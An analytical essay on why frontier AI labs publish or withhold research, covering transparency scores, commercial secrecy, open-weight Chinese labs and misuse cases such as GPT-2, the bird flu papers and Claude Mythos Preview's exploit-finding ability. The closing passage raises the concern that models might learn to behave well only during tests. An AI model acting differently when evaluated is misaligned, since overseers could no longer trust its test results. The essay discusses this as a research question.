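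Meta still counted as an open developer when its score fell, because Llama 4's weights were available to download. DeepSeek and Alibaba also score low despite releasing open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none came with the account of the training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that did release a model's weights, data and training code, but a public consortium has less to lose from explaining its data than a company that competes on it or faces copyright suits.

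The total score is a rough measure of how much a company reveals about its methods, because disclosing water use or whistleblower protections earns the same point as disclosing the amount of training data. The four items on basic information about the model are more useful here because they include its size and architecture. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on all four. OpenAI had left largely the same facts out of the GPT-4 report in 2023, so by this measure it had not become more open since.

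Companies disclose more about test results, which can help sell a model, but they do so selectively. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, the standard tests for qualities such as fairness. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually test their models for both capabilities and risks, but often give too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model worked out the answers or had already seen them in training.

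### What a count of papers leaves out

A count gives each paper equal weight. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and its far less informative GPT-4 report would each add one to the company's total. A six-month embargo delays a paper but may not change the yearly total. If Google had withheld the transformer paper in 2017, its count for that year would have been only one lower.

Citation counts correct for some of this, but only if the database includes the right papers. Strauss and colleagues found that OpenAI's papers had 17,709 citations. They add in a footnote that their data seem to lack "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", a well-known OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. Including that one paper would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters. A method that a lab never publishes can be just as important, but it gets no citations.

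Counts can also make companies look more secretive than they are. A researcher who posts a detailed report on a company website instead of submitting it to a conference misses out on referees' criticism, but may tell readers just as much. A study of conference papers would miss that report, along with everything on OpenAI's alignment blog.

The mathematical proofs the labs released in autumn 2026 are harder to classify. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long computers need to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm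 for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. In November both companies released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Those proofs also have Lean versions, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

The mathematics is fully open. Anyone can check the results, and the simpler proofs show how quickly other people could build on them. But the companies have not released the systems that found the proofs, and a proof contains no information about how a company trained its model, how much computing power the search took or how many attempts failed. People can use the theorem without knowing any of this, but someone who wants to build a machine that finds such theorems learns little more than that it is possible.

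The existing measures would work badly for these releases. Coakley and colleagues exclude theoretical papers from their analysis of documentation because a proof does not depend on outside code or data as an experiment does. The Transparency Index scores companies on their flagship models, so it could miss a system that a company keeps for internal use. A simple count would show the labs becoming slightly more open, even though outsiders had no access to the systems behind the results.

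Mathematicians have never had to publish how they found a proof, and nobody calls them secretive for leaving it out. But a lab can run the system that found a proof on the next problem, or sell access to it later. In Dasgupta and David's terms, the theorem belongs to science and the system to technology. The lab gives up very little by publishing the proof, because the proof reveals so little about the system.

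## Commercial secrecy: when a paper costs more than it earns

When a company publishes a method it paid to develop, its rivals can use it for free. Companies published for years anyway because papers brought them recruits, expert criticism and a good reputation. The commercial explanation for the labs' retreat is that they now lose more by giving methods away than they gain from those benefits. This explanation depends on three claims: published methods help rivals, patents do little to stop rivals from using them, and a lead over rivals is worth far more than it used to be.

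### What rivals gain from a published method

In 2022 EleutherAI, a largely volunteer group, released GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model with 20 billion parameters. Finding good training settings for a model of that size by trial and error is expensive, so the group used the settings in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper as a guide. EleutherAI was no threat to OpenAI's business, but a commercial rival could have saved money in the same way.

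Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, looked for this kind of borrowing among American manufacturers. They collected about 800,000 papers that company employees published between 1980 and 2015, and treated a patent's citation of a paper as a sign that the inventors had used the research. Companies published more when their own patents drew on their science, and less when rivals' patents did. A company's research also added less to its stock market value when rivals used it. Both kinds of citation became more common over the period, but rivals' citations grew faster.

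In the published version of their paper, the economists Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) expect companies that become more sensitive to rivals' use of their science to shift spending from research to development. They do not claim to have shown that such use causes companies to publish less, and their sample leaves out pure software firms.

One objection is that a paper costs a company money only if the company could have profited from the result itself. Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center is famous for discoveries that enriched Apple, Microsoft and 3Com. But it also produced the laser printer, which was close to Xerox's main business and, as Arora and colleagues point out, let the company recover its investment. Albergotti tells a similar story about RISC, a simplified processor design that IBM conceived in 1975 and set aside for lack of a business use. Researchers at Berkeley later spent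 years developing it. Almost every smartphone now contains a RISC-based processor, but IBM gave up little that it had planned to sell.

Frontier labs have less of this protection. They build very similar products, so one lab's improvement in training is likely to be useful to all the others.

Another objection is that every lab also reads its rivals' papers. Josh Albrecht, chief technology officer of the AI company Imbue, told Albergotti that most of the successful AI companies are "really building off stuff that was developed at Google or in academia". If every lab withholds its methods, each may end up worse off than if all had published. But a single lab has little reason to start publishing alone, since its rivals can read its papers and still keep their own work private.

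### Why patents protect training methods poorly

Patents are meant to let inventors disclose their inventions and still profit from them, by legally stopping others from using them for a time. This works badly for training methods because a lab would struggle to prove that a rival had copied its method. Customers see only the answers a model gives, and they can't reliably tell from those which training procedure the company used.

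Manufacturers have the same difficulty with their production processes. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 research and development labs in American manufacturing. Managers rated secrecy the most effective protection for new processes. They thought patents less effective for processes than for products, which competitors have to sell publicly. One chemical company researcher said that if a process is "difficult to police, we'll take a second look before patenting".

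Managers in the survey also gave their reasons for not patenting a recent invention. The most common was that competitors could legally invent around the patent. Managers also worried about how much a patent application reveals. The two problems make each other worse, because a rival who can read the design and lawfully change it gets most of the benefit without paying.

*Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2025) uses more recent survey data, from the US Census between 2008 and 2015, and covers companies closer to AI. Among information technology firms, 38 percent called trade secrets at least somewhat important, compared with 15 percent for patents. The category also includes telecoms companies and consultancies, and most firms in it considered neither form of protection important.

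Companies can combine patents and secrecy. Mezzanotti and Simcoe found that firms that value one form of protection tend to value the others too. Chemical companies, for example, sometimes patent part of an invention and keep the rest secret. A company can also patent a finding and publish a paper on it, since the patent makes the paper safer to release.

Weak patents also can't explain why the labs stopped publishing openly, because patents protected training methods no better in 2017, when Google was publishing freely. If commercial pressure made the labs secretive, something else must have changed, and the best candidate is the value of being ahead of competitors.

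### How much more a lead is worth

Google's transformer paper reports that its larger model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. A method that made such a run 10 percent cheaper would have saved very little money. Konwinski writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model now runs into billions of dollars. Saving 10 percent of $2 billion would be worth $200 million, and if the method were published, every rival training at that scale could save as much.

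Total spending has also risen sharply. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier with Nathan Sanders, puts the combined AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $380 billion in 2025 and a projected $650 billion in 2026.

These figures show what companies are willing to spend, not what a lead earns. Much of the money buys data centres, which a rival cannot copy by reading a paper. A lead also loses its value once others catch up, so a method they would find within weeks may be worth little, even in a much larger market. But because costs are high, the few companies able to exploit a training paper fully are the ones its publisher most wants to beat.

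### A rule for publishing or withholding

These considerations fit into a simple rule. A company that cares only about money should publish a method when

R + C > L(1 − p)

R is the gain in recruiting and reputation. C is the gain from using other people's improvements to the method. L is the value of the lead that the method gives the company while rivals lack it, and p is the chance that rivals find the method anyway, in which case secrecy protects nothing. The right-hand side is therefore the company's expected loss from publishing.

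The following numbers are invented to show how the choice can change:

| | Small market | Large market |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from publishing, R + C | $5 million | $50 million |
| Value of the lead, L | $2 million | $200 million |
| Chance that rivals find the method anyway, p | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Expected loss from publishing, L(1 − p) | $1.4 million | $140 million |
| Better choice | Publish | Withhold |

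In this example, the benefits of publishing are ten times larger in the large market, but the value of the lead is a hundred times larger, so the company should still withhold the method. A company can therefore become more secretive even as its reputation for research becomes more valuable.

The answer also depends heavily on p. In the large market, publishing becomes the better choice if rivals have more than a 75 percent chance of finding the method themselves. Labs have trouble estimating that chance because their rivals are secretive too, so a lab may spend years guarding a technique that all its competitors already use.

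The rule also explains why a company might delay a paper instead of blocking it, since a lead usually shrinks with time. In the large market, publishing becomes profitable once the remaining lead is worth less than about $71 million, provided that the benefits of publishing are still worth $50 million. Those benefits may fall during the delay, because another group could publish first and take the credit. Google's reported six-month embargo on strategic papers makes sense as a compromise between the risk of giving away a lead and the risk of losing credit.

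*Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) models this decision as a conflict between a firm and its scientists, because the scientists want to publish but publishing can help the firm's competitors. R also depends on a company's general reputation for letting people publish, while L depends on the particular method. A lab can therefore keep much of its reputation by publishing many papers of modest commercial value and withholding the few most valuable ones. Paper counts would then stay high while the papers revealed less about the best models, a pattern Daniel Zhang of Stanford described in 2024.

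### Google's transformer paper

Eight researchers, nearly all then at Google, wrote "Attention Is All You Need" in the spring of 2017. The paper introduced the transformer, which uses a step called attention to compare all the words in a sentence in parallel. Many earlier language networks processed one word at a time, so the transformer could learn from large amounts of text much faster. The researchers tested it mainly on translation.

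By the rule above, publishing was an easy choice. Google routinely published its research, and papers helped it compete for researchers. Nobody was selling access to large language models, so the lead had no obvious commercial value. Rivals also seemed likely to find something similar, because researchers in Montreal had published the idea of attention in 2014 and a Facebook team had just released another fast alternative to processing text word by word.

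Google had applied for a patent a few weeks before the paper appeared, and received it in 2019. The patent did not stop other companies from using the transformer. Its main claim describes two networks, one that processes the input and one that generates the output, but OpenAI's GPT models use only the second. Google obtained a separate patent on that version in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Google is not known to have sued anyone over either patent.

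Cohen and colleagues found that companies in industries such as telecommunications equipment and semiconductors often patent inventions to have something to bargain with or to deter lawsuits. Google's patents could serve those purposes even if Google never used them to keep a competitor out of the market.

Other companies made much of the money from the transformer. OpenAI built GPT on it, and Nvidia sold the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the audience at a 2024 event with seven of the paper's authors that "everything that we're enjoying today can be traced back to that moment", according to NVIDIA. By July 2023 the last of the eight authors was leaving Google. The businesses they had founded were together worth about $4.1 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives (2023).

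Google later paid more than $2 billion to bring back one of the authors, Noam Shazeer, along with part of the team from his company, Character.ai. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Shazeer left again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced a move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. A ban on papers doesn't stop people from leaving with what they know. Confidentiality agreements may stop them from handing over documents, but they will still remember which approaches failed.

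Google benefited from the transformer even after publishing it, using it in its own search engine and later in Gemini. Part of what it lost to OpenAI came from its caution about products. It had a capable conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but chose not to release it to the public at the time. If Google had kept the transformer secret but been just as slow to sell it, it might not have earned much more.

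The transformer paper is also an extreme case. None of Google's many other papers at that year's NeurIPS conference has had a comparable effect on the market, and nobody could reliably have identified this one in advance. A company determined never to publish another like it would have to withhold many ordinary papers too, which would do some damage to its standing with researchers.

### What scientists will give up in order to publish

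Albergotti writes that for about a decade, big technology companies attracted academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. If researchers value that promise, a company that withdraws it should have to pay them more.

It is hard to test whether scientists give up pay for the freedom to publish by comparing the salaries of those who can and cannot, because the most able scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) avoided this problem by comparing the offers each biologist had received before accepting a job. Offers that gave more room for science tended to pay less, even when Stern excluded university jobs. The pattern appeared only when comparing offers to the same person, which suggests that differences in ability had been hiding it. Schneier on Security cites studies that put the discount at roughly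 20 percent for industry research jobs that allow publication.

Scientists differ widely in how much they value publishing. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need to accept jobs that differed only in their rules on publishing. Many cared little about being able to publish, and some even seemed to regard it as a burden, so a company could keep its research secret fairly cheaply by hiring people like them. But the more able scientists generally wanted more money to give up publishing. Sauermann and Roach concluded that companies were unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish.

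That prediction has not held up well at the frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how they build their main models, yet they recruited Shazeer and Jumper from Google. Pay is an obvious reason. Schneier on Security mentions a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to one researcher.

The right to publish may still matter to scientists when their pay rises. A scientist willing to give up 20 percent of a $200,000 salary for it would forgo $40,000 a year. For someone on the reported Meta package, the same share would be $12.5 million a year. But the estimates of that share come from life scientists well before the AI boom, and there is no good reason to assume that it stays the same at such sums.

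Sauermann and Roach found that scientists value papers for different reasons, including career prospects and the wish to advance science. This is a better reason to think that money could replace publication, because someone who publishes mainly to impress future employers has less need to do so once the leading labs know their work. Many AI researchers also own shares in their employer, so they lose money if a paper helps a competitor. A researcher who wants to work on the largest models may have to join a closed lab, because universities can't afford the computing power.

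Secrecy can still be worth the extra pay to the companies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab has 500 researchers who would work for $800,000 a year if they could publish, but want $1 million if they can't. Secrecy then costs the lab $100 million a year in salaries. In the large-market example above, withholding one method avoided an expected loss of $140 million, so the lab comes out ahead if it finds at least one such method a year.

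Today's salaries probably matter more than publishing to many researchers, but not to all. Carlini left Google partly over its publication rules, and some DeepMind scientists reportedly left for the same reason. Anthropic's offer to let safety researchers publish suggests that the freedom to publish still helps somewhat with recruiting, although the offer covers work that Anthropic says it wants to share anyway.

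### The earlier decline of corporate science

Long before the AI boom, American companies were publishing less research. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi studied more than 4,000 listed companies between 1980 and 2006. Among companies that published at all, the average number of papers per year fell by about 60 percent, while the average number of patents roughly doubled. IBM published 1,212 papers in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its annual patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

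Part of the fall came from new companies that did little research. But companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s also published about a quarter less each decade. The decline was concentrated in highly cited work and leading journals, while the number of minor papers hardly changed.

This looks like what frontier labs have done, but Arora and colleagues think the main cause was different. They concluded that large companies had come to see less benefit in doing research themselves. Many could license inventions from universities or buy start-ups instead. The economists also considered whether companies were doing as much research as before and hiding more of it. If so, they reasoned, a strong publication record should have become harder to build and therefore more valuable to investors. But the value that the stock market placed on companies' past publications fell, while the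 value of their patents held up.

Secrecy cannot be ruled out entirely as a reason companies publish less. In 1989 IBM began requiring its scientists to earn between 25 and 50 percent of their reward points through patents. Patenting rose, and the company published far fewer minor technical disclosures.

Frontier labs spend more on research than ever and hire people from universities and from one another to do it, so their silence about their best models is hard to attribute to a loss of interest in science. They appear to publish less because some of their research has become so valuable, unlike the older companies, which mostly cut back because research seemed less useful to them. A count of papers alone cannot distinguish between these two reasons.

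The older pattern may still explain part of what happened at Google, where scientists who moved from protein research to Gemini might publish less even if nobody stopped them.

### Why Chinese labs still publish

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, have all released the weights of powerful models, along with technical reports that explain a good deal about how the models work. These companies compete fiercely with one another and with the American labs, so competition alone does not explain secrecy.

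Some of what they disclose is useful to rivals. When Moonshot released its model Kimi K2 in July 2025, it described a way to prevent a common kind of breakdown in training, and reported using it on 15.5 trillion tokens without a serious failure. The technique builds on Muon, a training algorithm that the independent researcher Keller Jordan and others published in 2024. Moonshot gained from other people's openness and then published its own improvement. C in the rule stands for this kind of exchange.

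A company that is behind has less to lose from publishing. When DeepSeek released V4, it estimated that it was still some months behind the best closed models. The American leaders may already know much of what such a company discovers, or have something better, so publishing may give them little they lack. Other followers could still benefit, but those that use the published weights also join a community that tests the model, writes software for it and finds ways to run it cheaply.

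Openness also does more for the reputation of a company that few customers know. Moonshot's Kimi chatbot lost ground in China after DeepSeek's rise in early 2025, and Reuters described Moonshot's release of K2 as an attempt to win back its market position. Foreign businesses that would not send confidential data to a Chinese company can run a downloaded model on their own computers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that closed methods offer only temporary protection. He argued that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team's knowledge, and that openness earned respect and helped attract talent.

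The companies also make money in different ways. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, so it can charge customers who rent its computers to run a free model. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and had less need for immediate revenue from its models. A free model makes it harder for competitors to charge high prices, which hurts the market leader more than a company with few paying customers.

Once a company has decided to release the weights, describing the architecture reveals little more. Anyone who runs the model needs to know its size and design, and can work out much of the rest by studying the files. The training data and the failed experiments are easier to hide, and the Chinese labs are much less open about those. DeepSeek, for example, describes V4's training data only briefly. The labs share information that helps customers, but they guard some of the details that would most help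 a rival train a similar model.

If this explanation is right, the Chinese labs should become more secretive as they catch up and earn more from their best models. Alibaba shows some signs of this. In September 2025 it offered its largest model, Qwen3-Max, only as a service, and in January 2026 it did the same with a reasoning version. It has continued to give away the weights of other models, including the large Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Later that year, Meta adopted a similar division between its strongest and smaller models.

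Unlike Alibaba, DeepSeek released the weights of even the larger version of V4 in 2026. That fits its position as a follower, which also means it has not yet had to decide, as Google and OpenAI did, whether to publish a method that no competitor had matched.

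## When research is withheld because it could be misused

Frontier labs also say that some of their work is too dangerous to publish. Their argument has three premises: some results help attackers more than defenders, withholding them delays attackers, and the delay is worth more than the scrutiny publication would have brought. These premises can be true of one result but not another, so the argument has to be tested case by case.

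### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe what determines whether attackers or defenders gain more from a paper. Attackers gain little from a result they could have found themselves, or from one they don't understand or lack the resources to use. The paper most helps attackers who can apply the result but could not have discovered it. Defenders gain when the paper alerts them to a danger they had missed, but only if a good defence exists and they can get it to everyone who needs it.

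Very capable groups benefit most from the new ideas in a release, less skilled groups benefit most from the code, and groups that can't pay for training benefit most from the model weights.

Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders. Programmers can usually fix the flaw completely within weeks, and automatic updates distribute the fix. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Security researchers therefore tend to publish flaws after giving the software's maker time to prepare a fix, a practice called responsible disclosure.

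Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key system in each building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium for a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

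Shevlane and Dafoe thought that much AI misuse would be hard to fix. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software patch can fix. A detector might help, but someone would have to run it on ordinary calls, and attackers could train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They reasoned from general features of each field and did not measure any harm. They also left out the wider benefits of publication, such as faster science.

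Shevlane and Dafoe disagreed with researchers who publish because someone else soon will, which is a good reason under the commercial rule. If every lab reasons this way about a dangerous result, it comes out even when all of them would have preferred to withhold it. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to ask instead which decision they would want the whole field to make.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), was less worried about misuse. He expected more openness to do good on balance in the near term, and noted that basic AI research is usually too general for anyone to withhold only its harmful uses. His main concern was a race to build AI far more capable than people. Suppose the leading developer needs six months to make a finished system safe. If openness has kept its rivals close behind, a less careful one could overtake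 it during the delay. This is a reason to withhold even methods that no criminal could use, and Anthropic gave a similar one in 2023 for not publishing capabilities research.

Bostrom also thought secrecy could make AI less safe. Developers get plenty of feedback on whether a system works but less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Outsiders may catch their mistakes. He thought openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else.

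### GPT-2

OpenAI first acted on these concerns with GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model in February and warned that people could use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. The company published a technical paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

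In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, in which it published larger versions of a model over time. According to its report on the experiment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits as model size increased.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at the time |
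|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The full model could produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

In August OpenAI cited research by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain in which 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had helped select the GPT-2 articles. By November, Cornell researchers had found that readers gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the next largest. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

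Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. But OpenAI found no cases of misuse, only some discussion of spam and phishing. It acknowledged that it could not see every threat. It was also monitoring for misuse while the largest model was still private, so its findings can't show what an immediate full release would have done.

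The delay did not produce a reliable defence. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the largest model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone. If 1 percent of a million posts were machine-written, a detector that misjudged 5 percent of each kind would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector might need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. At that accuracy, only about one in eleven flagged posts would be human-written.

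Withholding GPT-2 also did not stop others from building a similar model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students with no experience in language modelling trained a model of the same size and released its weights before OpenAI released its own. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. The students adapted code from Grover, a similar model whose makers had been more open. So OpenAI's restraint could delay people only for as long as other researchers also held back.

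Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced a replication of OpenAI's work and planned to release it in defiance of the lab, but decided against it after talking to OpenAI and others, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, which released GPT-NeoX-20B.

Many academics disliked OpenAI's decision from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that language researchers reacted largely negatively and that some saw the secrecy as a bid for media attention. In posts that Packt Hub collected, Mark Riedl called the announcement "a win-win-win for OpenAI", which could talk about saving the world while preventing replication. CSET noted that policy researchers were more favourable because they valued the attempt to develop norms, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially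 risky.

Hugh Zhang made a more detailed case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He argued that secrecy can help contain destructive technology, but that deceptive technology loses much of its power once people know about it. His example was Photoshop, which he said did little damage because everyone learned that photographs could be faked. He also thought GPT-2's writing was too incoherent to be dangerous, citing a sample in which unicorns had four horns. But he accepted that a short delay could be sensible if OpenAI committed to a release date.

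Public awareness has drawbacks that the Photoshop comparison leaves out. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that people who learn to distrust what they read may also stop believing true things. Still, the harm OpenAI feared from GPT-2 did not visibly appear, and the case is more useful as evidence about how to withhold a model than about the danger of releasing one.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists had faced a more dangerous version of the problem in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made an altered bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus, H5N1, rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier submitted a paper to Science and Kawaoka one to Nature.

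The US government had helped fund both projects, and it asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could only advise, and the journals were reluctant to cut the details unless researchers who needed them could get them another way. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted about a year.

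In February, a group of mostly flu specialists meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The US board met again in late March to read revised versions, and voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

The board had received new information about the danger and the benefits. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died. Flu specialists argued that public health workers could look for the same mutations in wild viruses. Nobody had found a practical way to give the details only to people with a good reason to see them. Publishing only a vague summary would have kept the details from those people while still revealing to everyone else that the experiment was possible, a fact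 Fouchier had already disclosed at a conference in September 2011.

The reversal doesn't prove that the first recommendation was wrong. Six members still opposed Fouchier's paper after hearing the new evidence, and the absence of a known attack since then is weak evidence against a risk that was always small in any one year. The board had no product to protect, so its first recommendation is good evidence that fear of misuse alone can lead people to withhold research. Those who wanted to withhold the details also had to persuade others who had read the same papers.

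### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives this ability as the main reason for not making the model generally available. Anthropic instead let selected organisations use it to secure important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

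Defenders could reduce the danger in this case because software flaws can usually be patched. But a model that finds flaws can keep finding more after each one is patched. If everyone had received the model on the same day, attackers could have exploited flaws faster than programmers fixed them. Early access gave defenders a head start, much as responsible disclosure does.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can exploit a flaw, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

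The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the increase may partly reflect more searching. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. It still thought that wide access would have forced software makers to patch much faster to prevent a rise in successful attacks.

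The restriction made it harder to check how dangerous the model was. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and suspected hype. Some people also thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that this was partly because some tests had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos.

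Anthropic did give some independent testers access to the model. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported "a step up over previous frontier models". The institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, Quinn reported for the technology site Digit.

The software developer Simon Willison thought the risks were credible and called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". On 9 June, only nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, as it explained in "Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5".

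### The case for the labs

GPT-2 did less harm than OpenAI had feared, but that doesn't mean the caution was a mistake. A lab has to decide whether to release a model before it knows how people will use it. If it withholds the model and its fears prove exaggerated, it can publish later, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

Delaying publication can be a worthwhile policy even if most of the delays turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each delay costs $10 million in lost research, and that one release in fifty would cause $1 billion of damage that a delay would prevent. Fifty delays would cost $500 million and prevent $1 billion of damage, although 49 of them would look unnecessary afterwards.

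Labs also can't easily separate useful results from dangerous ones. A training method that makes a model better at programming will probably make it better at attacking software. Some safety research has the same problem, because a paper that describes weaknesses in a model's safeguards can also help people get past them.

A lab that sells access to a model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it loses that control if someone else uses its method to build another model. So a lab can sell a model to the public and still be very worried about the method behind it, though critics can argue otherwise. The loss of control is a good reason to keep a powerful method from a reckless or hostile developer but, as with the details missing from the GPT-4 report, it has little to do with ordinary criminals.

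### How to tell a safety motive from a commercial one

The most useful evidence comes from cases where the possible motives point in different directions.

| What the lab has | Fear of misuse | Fear of a race | Commercial advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheaper way to train models | Mostly publish | Withhold | Withhold |
| A model that is unusually good at attacks | Restrict | No clear prediction | Sell |
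| A technique that makes any model safer | Publish | Publish | Withhold if customers will pay for it |
| Evidence that its own model behaves badly | Publish, unless it helps attackers | Publish | Withhold |

OpenAI's decisions about what to release with GPT-2 fit a fear of misuse fairly well. It published the model's design, which competent rivals could use, but withheld the weights and code, which help people with less money or skill. With GPT-4 it withheld the design details too, which fits a desire for commercial advantage or fear of a race better than fear of ordinary misuse.

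We can't tell from the first row of the table whether a lab withholds research for commercial reasons or because it shares Bostrom's worry about a race, so how the lab treats safety research is the better test.

A safety motive is also more believable when acting on it costs the company money. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for nine weeks, and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing severe risks, had not required this. The company got a great deal of publicity, but Epoch AI's findings make it unlikely that publicity was the only reason for the restriction. The restriction is no evidence about why Anthropic keeps its methods secret, though. Only about one page of the system card's more than 240 describes the training data and process.

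Google was also cautious with LaMDA, to its own disadvantage. Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, told a researcher that this caution came mainly from ethical concerns, and that everyone in her management chain was genuinely worried about such models falling into the wrong hands. Google was sceptical of using the models even in its own products, which is hard to explain by a wish to profit from them.

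### Safety research that stays inside the labs

Companies publish a good deal of safety research, but counting their papers can't show how much they withhold. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons. He added that most of this work "isn't published".

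An OpenAI researcher disputed part of this in an online discussion. The researcher thought OpenAI published most of its work on risks to humanity's survival, and that the unpublished work mostly concerned practical risks. Another participant said they had met resistance to publishing on several projects at OpenAI. The researcher then accepted that their own experience was unusually good and that other people had probably been blocked.

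Labs may have innocent reasons for not publishing much of their work. A paper can take weeks to write, and many internal results are too small to justify the effort. A collection of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards is dangerous to share, like a collection of computer viruses. Some researchers also worry that future models will be trained on papers about how developers test them and will learn to behave well only during tests.

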